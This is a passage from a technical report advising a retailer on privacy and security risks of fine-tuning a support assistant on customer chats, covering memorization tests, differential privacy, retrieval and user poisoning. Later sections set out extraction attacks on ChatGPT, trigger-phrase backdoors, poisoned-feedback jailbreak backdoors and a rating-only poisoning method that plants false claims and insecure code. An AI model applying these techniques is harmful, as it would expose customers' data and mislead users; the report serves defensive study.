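| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The alarming figures for a single copy may be too high. The researchers counted copies of each email, but a number in someone's signature can appear in several different emails. The Enron emails have also been public for years, so the models may have already trained on some of them. The results don't include a rate for the models before fine-tuning, which would help settle this.

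Noor and colleagues had a better control, 1,000 email addresses and phone numbers that they kept out of training. They planted another 800 in the training data at one to 50 copies each. Llama-3.2-1B, which both teams tested, revealed only 16.4% of the planted values at five copies, compared with 73.6% in the Enron experiment. The rate rose to 64.4% at ten copies and 94.7% at 20. For Gemma-3-1B, it stayed near zero through ten copies and reached 61.7% at 50.

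To check that repetition made the values recoverable, Noor and colleagues retrained Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 values, varying how many times each appeared in the training data. They recovered none of the values when each appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times and 90% when each appeared ten times.

Differences in the data and training settings could explain the two studies' different results. In the Enron experiment, nearly a quarter of the training examples contained a target phone number, compared with about a tenth in the other study. The retailer can't rely on either study to determine how many copies are safe, and will have to measure this with its own model, data and settings.

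Model size also affects how much training text can be extracted. In another test, Al Sahili and colleagues used passages from the models' original training data that had been picked for being fairly easy to extract. The share recovered rose from 19.8% for a model with 125 million weights to 70.6% for one with 6 billion. A company that switches to a larger model should repeat its leak test, even if the data stays the same.

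### Whether new training brings back old secrets

Since the retailer trains an update every month, it also needs to know whether the model still reveals details from earlier months. Li and colleagues trained models first on names and email addresses, then on unrelated Wikipedia text. After the Wikipedia training, GPT-2 Medium, an older and fairly small model, gave the correct email address for 42 of 100 people.

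The attackers had no real email addresses to train on, so they then had the model generate guesses and trained an adapter on the 50 to which it assigned the highest probability. Recovery rose to 63 of 100, and the gain across six models ranged from 6 to 21 percentage points. The attack still worked when the 50 guesses were about different people.

To test whether the adapters had only taught the model to guess better, the researchers attached them to a version that had never trained on the 100 addresses. That version got 13 addresses right both with and without the adapters, so the extra addresses depended on the earlier training.

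The attack gained much less when the researchers paired names with random strings, which suggests that it relies partly on the predictable way companies form email addresses. It gained almost nothing on a model that had been through an unlearning procedure. The attacker must be able to fine-tune the model, which the retailer's customers can't do.

However, the retailer itself fine-tunes the model every month. These updates are not designed to recover old addresses, but their training data may include many conversations in which the assistant confirms an address. The experiment does not show that ordinary support data has the same effect. The retailer can check by testing whether the model, after each update, reproduces strings planted in the training data for earlier updates.

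### What has come out of production chatbots

The best-known extractions of training data from commercial chatbots date from before 2025. In one, researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. After several hundred repetitions, it began to output other text, including some of its training data. In another, researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to weaken the training that makes ChatGPT behave like an assistant, and recovered pieces of New York Times articles. The 2026 survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* credits these two methods with making large-scale recovery possible through public interfaces.

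*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported recovering as much as 85–90% of some copyrighted books from fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Cooper, who works on extraction, considers that figure invalid because it counts any five-word match and pools matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts were also detailed summaries of the passages, so they could give away some of the wording. Cooper does accept the longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, as real extraction.

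All these attacks sought text from the models' earlier training, such as articles and books, not customers' conversations. Outsiders would find it hard to measure how much a production assistant reveals about its customers, because they have no copy of the conversations to compare with its answers. The company has a copy, so it is much better placed to measure this.

### Comparing two versions of a model

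*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker who can query a model before and after an update can compare its outputs to learn what the company added to its training data.

Suppose that after "Dana Whitlock, 14" the old model gives the word "Larch" a probability of 0.1%, and the new model gives it 5%. An attacker who sees only the new model could miss "Larch", because it may not be the most likely next word. Comparing the two models makes the fifty-fold increase easy to notice.

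For each token in a phrase, the researchers subtract its probability under the old model from its probability under the new one, given the tokens before it. The sum of these differences is the phrase's differential score, so a five-token phrase can score at most 5. A search program builds phrases one token at a time and keeps those with the highest scores.

In one test, the researchers trained a small model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 messages from a newsgroup about the Middle East added. They compared the two models' predictions, starting from only the word "Turkey", and "Turkey searched an American plane" ranked second among possible phrases. That sentence appeared six times in the added messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search using only the new model did not rank it in the top 10,000.

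Adding harmless data to the update did not reliably hide the private data. When the researchers retrained from scratch, the score of a planted phrase stayed at about 0.23 however much other data they added. When they continued training the old model, as the retailer does, the score was higher, between 0.34 and 0.52. A further round of training on public data alone reduced it to 0.01, but an attacker who can query the model between those two rounds would still get the higher score.

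These models were tiny by today's standards, but newer work on larger ones points the same way. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, looked at the reverse case, in which a company retrains a model without certain data. They start from the new model's probabilities and exaggerate the difference from the old model:

log *q* = log *p*(new) + *w* × (log *p*(old) − log *p*(new))

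With *w* = 2, a word that was ten times as likely under the old model as under the new one gets a hundred-fold boost. On one benchmark, the attack recovered 22.4% of the removed passages exactly from Phi-1.5, compared with 10.1% using the old model alone. For Llama 2 the gain was smaller, from 38.4% to 43.8%. The attacker had to know the first half of each passage and have token probabilities from both versions of the model.

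A company can make such comparisons harder by not showing probabilities. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that returning only part of the model's predictions weakened their attack without making the model less useful. Hiding probabilities doesn't remove the risk, because an attacker can estimate them by asking repeatedly. In the example above, 100 attempts would produce "Larch" about five times with the new model and probably never with the old one. An attacker who saved the old model's answers also doesn't need access to both versions at once. During a staged release, when some customers have the update and others don't, a person with several accounts might have access to both.

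### Testing for leaks with planted strings

The retailer can measure memorization directly by adding unique made-up strings to the training data and then trying to recover them from the trained model.

1. **Choose a format.** A made-up order code with six random digits has 1,000,000 possible values. The strings should sit in sentences like those in real conversations, and none should belong to a real customer. The retailer also sets aside some codes that it will never train on.
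2. **Set the number of copies.** The retailer could plant 20 strings at each of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 copies, for a total of 760 conversations, or 1.5% of its 50,000. In the procedure in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), planted examples replace an equal number of ordinary ones, so the dataset stays the same size.
3. **Train as usual.** The model, settings and number of passes over the data should be those of the real update. A gentler test run would probably memorize less.
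4. **Rank each string.** The retailer computes the model's loss on the planted code and on every alternative in the same sentence, then ranks them from lowest to highest loss.
5. **Compute the exposure.** This is log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).
6. **Try to extract the string.** The retailer gives the model the text before the code and checks whether the code appears in the output.

With 1,000,000 candidates, a string that ranks first has an exposure of log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 19.9 bits. At rank 1,000 it is about 10 bits, and at rank 500,000 it is 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker would need if they tried the candidates in the model's order. A string the model has never trained on should rank near the middle on average, so an exposure of around 1 bit means the test found no memorization.

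Ranking a million candidates for each of 100 strings takes 100 million loss calculations, so researchers often use fewer candidates. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of models for computer security teams, ranks each planted network address against 100 similar ones, while *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 256 alternatives. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) describes another option, which is to have the model itself generate the candidates.

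A small pool of alternatives caps the exposure score. With 100 alternatives, the maximum is 6.7 bits, and a string the model never trained on has about a 1% chance of reaching it by luck. Among 20 such strings, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. The retailer should therefore also score the codes it set aside.

Exposure and extraction can give different results because exposure ranks a planted code only against other codes. The code may rank first among a million while the model is still much more likely to write something else, such as a request for more information. Noor and colleagues found exposure to be a weak guide to which strings a model would output, so the last step is essential.

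The choice of string also affects the result. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues recovered phrases made of rare words more easily than phrases that began with common ones. A test that uses only natural-looking codes may miss the risk that an unusual surname can be recovered, and one that uses only gibberish may exaggerate that risk for an ordinary address. The retailer should plant both kinds, some in the customer's messages and some in the assistant's.

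What test strings measure depends on where in the pipeline they are inserted. Strings added after redaction measure only what the model memorizes. Strings added to the raw logs test redaction and training together, and show what reaches the model in practice.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the retailer plants 100 strings once each and extracts none. At 95% confidence, the true extraction rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the 1,800 personal details that redaction missed leak at that rate, an attacker could recover about 53 of them. This assumes that real details are as easy to extract as planted ones, but some will be more repetitive or more distinctive.

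The chance of finding leaked data also depends on the number of attempts. If a model has a 0.1% chance of giving an address per request, a tester who asks ten times has about a 1% chance of finding it, while an attacker who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance. Noor and colleagues recovered a few values from Gemma-3-1B by sampling ten answers, although the model's most likely answer had revealed none of them. When they trained with differential privacy, they recovered nothing in 9,600 tests, but they warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

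A test can also miss leaks that a different kind of attack would expose. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, studied models that can fill in gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing only from left to right. Asking such a model to fill in the blanks in a redacted copy of its training data recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many personal details as giving it only the text before each blank. If a retailer trains this type of model on customer transcripts, an attacker who steals redacted copies could use the model to recover some of the removed details.

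Finally, exact matching misses paraphrased leaks. The model might tell someone that a teacher in a certain small town has just had twins without repeating any sentence from the transcript, and testing for the planted codes would not detect this.

### Whether laboratory tests overstate the danger

In most of these experiments, the attacker gets a lot of help. Al Sahili and colleagues supplied the email up to the phone number, and Wu and colleagues supplied half of each passage. A stranger who opens the retailer's chat window has neither. In the task-bot experiment, the best precision for whole summaries was 42% when the attacker had no part of a real summary and over 70% when the attacker had part of one.

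A stranger would also struggle to tell real details from invented ones. In Al Sahili and colleagues' tests on text from the models' original training, about half of the main model's top-ranked answers were wrong, even when it was prompted with the true prefix. The model's confidence helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. For the fine-tuned models, it distinguished correct phone numbers from incorrect ones with an AUC of about 0.91, but an attacker needs token probabilities to use it.

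Most tests try one prompt on one version of a model. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) argues that real attackers can extract more by varying the prompt and querying several versions. The tests used open models whose training data is public. Small changes to the prompt extracted over 20% more text, and using several checkpoints extracted up to 1.5 times as much as any single one. Combining the methods extracted up to twice as much. Some passages came out only with a shorter prompt or an earlier checkpoint, so an attack that extracts less on average can still find text that a stronger one misses.

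An attacker would probably gain less than this doubling in practice. Because they have the training data to check against, More and colleagues can count a passage as extracted if any attempt reproduces it. An attacker without that data would have to pick the right answer from a larger set of wrong ones. Their attacks also start from real prefixes, so the objection that a stranger wouldn't have any still applies.

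That objection is fairly convincing when the attacker is a stranger trying to collect thousands of addresses, but much less so when the attacker is a former partner or a colleague who knows the customer's name and where she shops. Support assistants also use stock sentences, so anyone who has used the retailer's chat can guess how a line confirming an address begins. The retailer should therefore run its extraction test twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only a name and a stock sentence. The gap between the two extraction rates will show how much of the measured risk depends on knowledge that few attackers have.

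## Training so that less is memorized

Leak tests detect memorized details only after training. The retailer can reduce memorization during training by changing the data, how many times the model trains on it, or the training method. The easiest changes reduce how often the model trains on the same detail.

### Fewer copies and fewer passes

Removing duplicates from training data is an old and well-tested way to reduce memorization. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found about ten times less memorization in models pretrained on deduplicated text. However, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that any method fast enough for very large datasets will miss some near-copies. In the Pile, a large public training dataset, a tenth of the passages that appear 32 times also have more than 32 near-copies, according to *The Mosaic Memory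 of Large Language Models* (2024).

The same address can appear in support chats that otherwise have nothing in common, so comparing whole conversations won't find it. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) adapts deduplication by removing records that repeat an email address. The retailer could go further by searching each conversation for the customer's name, address and phone number, which its order system already holds, and removing any that the redaction filter missed.

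Each pass over the data has roughly the same effect as adding another copy of it. Noor and colleagues trained for three passes, so their models trained three times on values that were planted only once. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) tracked a Llama model during fine-tuning and found that after a certain number of steps, memorization kept rising while accuracy barely improved. The retailer can therefore stop training when the model's score on conversations outside the training set stops improving.

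Suppose a customer has 30 conversations in the training set and gives her address once in each. If the address is unusual and the redaction filter misses it in one conversation, it will probably miss it in the others too. With three passes over the data, the model could train on that address 90 times. If the retailer uses at most two conversations per customer and makes one pass, the model trains on it only twice.

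### Training an adapter

A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two small tables of numbers whose product is added to them. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 16.8 million entries. For that table, an adapter of rank 16, a common size, trains one table of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096. Together these have 131,072 entries, or 0.8% as many as the original.

Wang and Li (2025) found in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* that models fine-tuned with adapters produced almost no copied text. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, on scientific papers for ten passes. They also tested GPT-2 and Llama 3 models on conversations between patients and doctors. They sampled 1,000 texts from each model and compared them with the training data.

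A plagiarism detector checked samples from the GPT-2 models trained on papers for exact copying, paraphrase and reused ideas. When each paper appeared 20 times in the training data, over half the samples from the fully fine-tuned small GPT-2 contained paraphrased material. With adapters, the rate stayed near zero regardless of model size or number of copies. On a broader measure of similarity in meaning, fewer than five samples from an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained with adapters came close to a training text. Adapters also performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning.

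These tests are much easier for a model to pass than the ones in the previous section. Wang and Li gave the model only a marker for the start of a text, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks might recover more. Comparing whole texts for similarity can also miss a real phone number in an otherwise new sentence. Noor and colleagues also attacked adapters, and they got their high extraction rates by supplying the text before each missing value. Wang and Li's result is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker who already knows the customer's name could extract.

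Adapters also make membership inference harder, but how much harder depends on the data. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, set their attack to a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of texts not used in training. On one news dataset, it identified 99.0% of the training texts for a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 and 17.6% for an adapted one. On another, it identified 46.7% with an adapter. A different attack, which compares the target model with a similarly trained one, reached an average AUC of 0.93 against adapters in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*.

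Studies differ on whether adapters reduce quality. *SOFT* reports a significant loss, while the study of Llama training above found slightly better peak accuracy with adapters than with full fine-tuning. Since an adapter is also cheaper to train, the retailer has good reason to start with one and measure the difference in quality on its own data.

### What differential privacy guarantees

None of these measures limits what a cleverer attacker might learn. Differential privacy does, by adding randomness to training so that the result would be almost as likely without any one record. If *D* and *D*′ are two datasets that differ by one record, *M* is the training process and *S* is any set of possible results, then *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if:

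Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*] + δ

Epsilon (ε), often called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failing to meet that limit. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an ε below 10 as reasonable and below 1 as strong. It advises setting δ below one divided by the number of protected records, which is 0.00002 for 50,000 conversations.

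When δ is zero, ε limits how confident an observer can become that a record was used in training. Seeing the trained model multiplies the observer's odds by at most e^ε. If the odds start even, the observer's confidence can rise to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Maximum confidence, starting from 50% | Maximum confidence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
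| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 8, a common choice in research, the guarantee still allows an attacker to be nearly certain whether a record was in the training data. Real attacks are much less accurate, because the guarantee has to hold even against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset. In the benchmark above, private training at ε = 8 reduced the attack's average AUC against adapters from 0.93 to 0.64. The AUC was higher, at 0.71, when the fine-tuning text resembled the model's original training data. Noor and colleagues extracted nothing at ε = 3, 5 or 8. Because the mathematical limit is so loose, a company that chooses ε = 8 is relying mostly on these measurements.

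### How private training works

The usual method is DP-SGD, which modifies ordinary training. It works with gradients, which list how each weight should change in response to a training example.

1. **Draw a random batch.** If each of the retailer's 50,000 conversations has a 1% chance of selection, a batch contains about 500.
2. **Clip each contribution.** The program computes a separate gradient for each conversation and shrinks any that exceed a fixed length. If the limit is 1, it multiplies a gradient of length 5 by one-fifth and leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged.
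3. **Add noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients, then adds a random number to the total for each weight. The noise is scaled to the clipping limit, so it can hide the largest contribution any conversation can make.
4. **Update the model.** The program divides the noisy total by the expected batch size and adjusts the weights.
5. **Track the budget.** Every step reveals a little more about the data. Accounting software combines the number of steps, the chance of selection and the amount of noise into a total ε for the chosen δ.

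Larger batches help because the program adds the same amount of noise to the total however many conversations are in the batch, so the average from a batch of 5,000 contains one-tenth as much noise as the average from a batch of 500. However, larger batches also include each conversation more often, which uses more of the privacy budget. Private training is also considerably slower because the program computes a separate gradient for each conversation. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) presents JAX Privacy, an open-source library that carries out these steps.

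Clipping without noise reduces accuracy less than clipping with noise, though it gives no privacy guarantee. In Noor and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.2-1B, it cut extraction of values that appeared ten times in the training data from 64% to nearly zero, with no loss of accuracy. But when values appeared 50 times, the attack recovered all of them. For Gemma-3-1B, clipping raised extraction at 50 copies from 62% to 83%.

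### Protecting a person instead of a message

The guarantee applies to whatever the company counts as one record. If the retailer counts each message as a record, the guarantee protects each message separately, even though a customer may repeat her address in many of them. Counting each conversation as a record is better, but if a customer has 30 conversations, the guarantee still doesn't cover them as a whole.

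The standard rule for converting a guarantee for one conversation into one for 30 multiplies ε by 30. A guarantee of ε = 1 becomes ε = 30, and the limit on the change in odds rises from 2.7 to about 10 trillion. The δ term also grows past 1, and the formula then no longer rules anything out. An attacker may still fail to learn about this customer, but the guarantee no longer ensures that.

User-level differential privacy treats everything from one customer as a single record. The company first limits how many conversations each customer can contribute. It can then sample conversations as before and add more noise, or sample customers and clip each one's combined contribution. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Ganesh and Charles (2025) compared these two methods on a model with 350 million weights, using news articles and posts from the programming site Stack Overflow.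 Both produced better models than no fine-tuning.

Sampling customers worked better in most cases. The exceptions, at least on the news data, were when the researchers wanted more privacy or used little computing power. However, the abstract of *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* lists strong privacy as a condition under which sampling customers is significantly better. The retailer would need to compare both methods on its own data.

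Ganesh and Charles also proved that sampling conversations requires far less noise than previously calculated. For that method, they recommend setting the limit at the median number of examples per user. A higher limit keeps more data but requires more noise to protect the heaviest users. In customer support the median would probably be one or two conversations, so the retailer would lose little data from most customers. The limit also makes it harder for one account to poison the model.

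Even then, the guarantee covers each account rather than each person. By the conversion rule above, someone with two accounts gets protection at ε = 2 if each account has ε = 1. A customer's conversation about sending a present also contains the recipient's address. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by assigning each example to everyone it concerns, then choosing a subset in which nobody has too many examples. To use this method, the retailer would first have to identify the recipients.

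Monthly updates also use up the privacy budget. If a customer's data is used in 12 updates, each with a user-level ε of 1, simple addition gives a total ε of 12 for the year. More precise accounting may give a lower total.

### What private training costs in quality

The losses vary widely. At ε = 5, the score of Noor and colleagues' Llama model fell from 90% to 78% on classifying news articles, and from 79% to 47% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Gemma-2-2B fell from 87% to 74% on the second task. These figures may overstate the unavoidable losses, because the researchers kept the batch size at 64 and used the same learning rate for private and ordinary training. Private training usually needs much larger batches and separately chosen settings.

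*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) reports smaller losses in performance with reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and a program rewarded the correct ones. At ε = 8, the model kept 85% and 90% of the improvement from non-private training on two sets of math problems, but only 45% on common-sense questions. A retailer could use this method where software can check the outcome, such as whether a refund matches the order. But the privacy guarantee covers each problem separately, not all the problems from one person together.

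Private training is especially bad at teaching new facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles about AI that were newer than its original training data. They then had it write articles on the same topics and checked the claims. The model got 32.9% of claims right before fine-tuning, 37.7% after fine-tuning without privacy, and 31.6% after private fine-tuning at ε = 8, so private training taught it essentially nothing about these topics.

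The researchers found that a privately trained model learns a fact only if the fact appears several times in the training data, and that stricter privacy budgets can prevent it from learning even repeated facts. The retailer's model might still learn a returns policy that appears in thousands of conversations. It would probably not learn how to fix a rare fault in a new kettle, and might confidently make up a fix.

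Some methods preserve more of a model's quality by protecting less of the data. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies private preference tuning to models with up to 32 billion weights and reports no notable loss of quality. The method hides only which of two replies a person preferred, on the assumption that the text itself is not secret. In a support chat, however, the text may include a customer's address, which is usually much more sensitive than the customer's rating of a reply.

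At the other extreme, Google trained a model from scratch with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights and an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A test on about a million training samples detected no memorization, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Fine-tuning an existing model with differential privacy avoids most of that loss in performance, but leaves the model's original training data unprotected.

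### Synthetic conversations, users' devices and separate adapters

The retailer could instead use differential privacy to train a second model that writes synthetic conversations, and then train the assistant on these by ordinary methods. The assistant has the same privacy guarantee as the second model, because further processing doesn't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data. If the second model is trained without differential privacy, its conversations have no such guarantee and may copy real ones.

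Ponomareva and colleagues prefer private synthetic data for practical reasons. Staff can read, filter and label it, which strict private training prevents them from doing with the original data. The company can also use it for many models without using more of the privacy budget, and can restrict access to the model that generated it or delete that model.

The retailer could train the writing model on far more than 50,000 conversations because it would not need to label them. With more customers in each batch, the same noise would matter less. The main weakness is that the noise hides rare cases, which are often the most useful for training. Training on new real conversations each month also uses more of the privacy budget.

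Federated training keeps the original text on users' devices. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's data and sends back only the changes to the weights, which a server averages. Those changes can still reveal something about the text, so the company needs differential privacy as well. Federated training suits a phone keyboard, whose maker may have no other reason to collect what people type. The retailer's assistant already receives every conversation on its own servers, so federated training would add work without removing the main store of data.

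Separate adapters keep one retailer's data out of another's assistant, and a supplier can delete a retailer's adapter when that retailer leaves. However, they do not protect a retailer's customers from one another, because the assistant can still reveal one customer's address to another. A small retailer's adapter may also need more passes over its data, which increases memorization. Private training can't easily protect each retailer as a single record. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, private fine-tuning typically needs at least tens of thousands of records, and few suppliers have that many business customers.

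### Looking details up instead of training on them

The assistant can also use information that its model was never trained on. With retrieval, software searches a document store and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. A per-user memory works the same way, but stores notes about one customer, such as her delivery preferences. When that customer signs in, the software loads her notes for that conversation only.

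The main risk is then a failure of access control. If a programming error loads the wrong customer's notes, the assistant can reveal them in full without an extraction attack. The search software should therefore check the customer's identity before it returns anything, so that the assistant never receives other people's details. Telling the assistant to keep those details secret is not enough, because a prompt injection could override that instruction.

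Retrieval also makes deletion much easier. The retailer can remove a customer's notes from the store, the search index and any saved copies, and the next answer won't use them. Backups take longer to clear, but the company knows where they are. Removing the same details from a trained model requires retraining or unlearning. Retrieval handles new facts better too, since a changed returns policy takes effect as soon as someone edits the document.

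Retrieval is less effective for teaching skills. A document can contain an instruction to check the order before answering, but Meituan needed repeated training to make its smaller model do such things reliably.

### What the retailer should do

The retailer should train the assistant in skills and have it retrieve facts, such as delivery details from the order system and policies from the document store. The monthly update then needs to teach the assistant when to look up an order, what to ask the customer and when to call in a person. Names and addresses help little with this, so removing them from the training data should reduce quality only slightly.

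A sensible starting point is to train a LoRA adapter for one pass on redacted conversations, using at most two from each customer. The retailer should leave out conversations about health and other especially sensitive subjects. These steps take little work and greatly reduce the repetition that made details easy to extract in the experiments.

The retailer should not release a differentially private version by default. If its 50,000 conversations come from 40,000 customers, it has enough data to try private training, but not a lot. The published losses in quality are large enough that the assistant could give customers worse advice about refunds or faulty products. The retailer should still train a version with user-level privacy alongside the ordinary one, and compare their quality and whether they reveal planted strings. If the private version is nearly as good, or the ordinary one reveals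 strings planted in only one or two conversations, the retailer should release the private version.

A pharmacy or a bank, by contrast, should by default train with user-level privacy, or rely on retrieval and not train on customers' conversations at all. These conversations are sensitive even without names, and redacting the sensitive part would remove the subject of the conversation.

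## How users can poison an update

Customers who supply a company's training data can also try to control what the model learns. The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Microsoft had designed Tay to learn from its conversations with users. Some users sent it racist and sexist messages, and Tay began to post similar ones. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

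It is still unclear how much of this was poisoning. Many of the worst tweets came from a "repeat after me" function, which let any user make Tay post a sentence word for word. That is closer to prompt injection, since it needs no training. But Tay also wrote offensive replies that nobody had dictated, including one that denied the Holocaust. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack without explaining how it worked. PCWorld reported at the time that many people believed Tay also learned the phrases it repeated. The research organization MITRE came to the same conclusion in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to a copy of the entry on PromptRiskDB, users skewed Tay's dataset, and Tay then used the same language with people who had not prompted it.

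Tay could apparently change within hours, but the retailer's assistant keeps the same weights between updates, so an attacker has to get planted material into next month's training data and wait for the update.

### What each attacker controls

The harm an attacker can do depends largely on which parts of a training example they control.

| Attacker | Prompt | Reply | Rating or label | Example at the retailer |
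|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes training examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | A supplier of sample conversations |
| Labels examples | Sometimes | No | Yes | A contractor who compares replies |
| Customer | Yes | Only indirectly | Yes | Anyone with an account |

Someone who writes training examples can demonstrate the behavior they want the model to learn. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested this by adding examples containing a trigger phrase, such as "James Bond", to the kind of data that companies collect from users. The trained models then made errors when the phrase appeared, while their accuracy on ordinary text stayed the same. Larger models were often easier to poison.

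Someone who labels examples has to work with text written by other people or by the model. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) describes an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and always marks the more harmful of two replies as the better one. The company uses these labels to train a reward model, which learns to predict people's preferences. The reward model still usually scores harmful replies low, but scores them high when the secret word is present. The company then trains the chatbot on those scores, and the attacker hopes that it learns the same exception for requests nobody labeled. Fendley and colleagues note that this attack may need an impractical amount of poisoned data.

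An attacker who can only flip labels in a finished dataset has even less freedom. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains that this attacker cannot add new comparisons, and that the effect of a flipped label on the model is indirect and hard to predict.

A user can write any prompt and rate the answer, but cannot write the answer unless the company also trains on user-edited answers.

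### Planting a claim with ratings alone

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could poison a model by rating its replies. There were reasons to expect little damage: honest ratings far outnumber hostile ones, customers can't write the replies, and researchers had often described preference tuning as changing a model's tone and style but not its knowledge.

An attacker can reward a false statement only after the model produces it. Hillel and colleagues used a prompt that has the model choose at random between a normal statement and a false one. The attacker approves the response if it is the false statement and rejects it if it is the normal one, so the feedback helps the attack either way.

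The attack depends on the prompt producing the false statement only some of the time. If the model always gave the false statement, a reward could hardly raise its probability, and the weights would barely change. If the model never gave it, the attacker would have nothing to approve. A probability near 50% avoids both problems.

Other customers will never type the contrived prompt, so the attack works only if the model also learns to answer ordinary questions with the false statement. This can happen because the same weights process every prompt, so training that makes a statement more likely after one prompt can also make it more likely after similar ones. The attacker can increase the similarity by including the ordinary question in the contrived prompt. Hillel and colleagues hypothesize that the model then associates the false statement with the question itself.

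Suppose a rival seller wants the retailer's assistant to tell people that a certain kettle is unsafe. The seller would repeatedly use the contrived prompt to get the assistant to make that claim, and approve each response. If the attack worked, the assistant would be more likely after the next update to repeat the claim to customers who simply asked about the kettle.

### How ratings change the model

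Hillel and colleagues tested two methods of preference tuning, KTO and DPO. Both compare the model in training with a frozen copy of the model from before training. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, they calculate:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = log [probability of *y* under the new model ÷ probability of *y* under the frozen copy]

This value starts at zero. It becomes positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if less likely.

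KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from single ratings such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The loss for one rated reply is:

1 − σ(*f* × β × [*r*(*x*, *y*) − *z*])

Here *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, β controls how sharply the loss responds, and *z* measures how far the model's replies overall have moved from the frozen copy's. Lowering this loss makes approved replies more likely and rejected ones less likely.

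DPO, or Direct Preference Optimization, learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt:

−log σ(β × [*r*(*x*, preferred reply) − *r*(*x*, rejected reply)])

This loss starts at 0.69. With β at 0.1, the value used in the experiments, it falls to 0.63 if training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one.

Neither the DPO nor the KTO formula accounts for who gave the rating, whether they meant it, or whether the reply is true. The retailer collects thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on single replies, so its data suits KTO better than DPO.

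### What the attack achieved

Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights. Hillel and colleagues trained it with KTO on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. They then asked the model about the planted material without the contrived prompt, first as a choice between two statements and then as an open question.

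| Planted material | Choice of two, before | Choice of two, after | Open answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | 5% | 51% | No clear effect |
| The same, with the ordinary question in the prompt | 5% | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | – | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a short general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only such scores would not notice the attack. The insecure code switched off the check that a program is connected to the genuine website, which could let someone intercept the data.

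Even with only 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while the clean ones mostly concern other things and don't counteract them.

In the retailer's training set of 50,000 conversations, 100 poisoned ratings would be 0.2%. One person could submit them in a month by rating three or four conversations a day. A limit of two conversations per customer would force the attacker to use 50 accounts.

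The retailer's choice of a LoRA adapter does not prevent this kind of attack. Hillel and colleagues trained adapters too, at rank 16.

### Where the attack was weak

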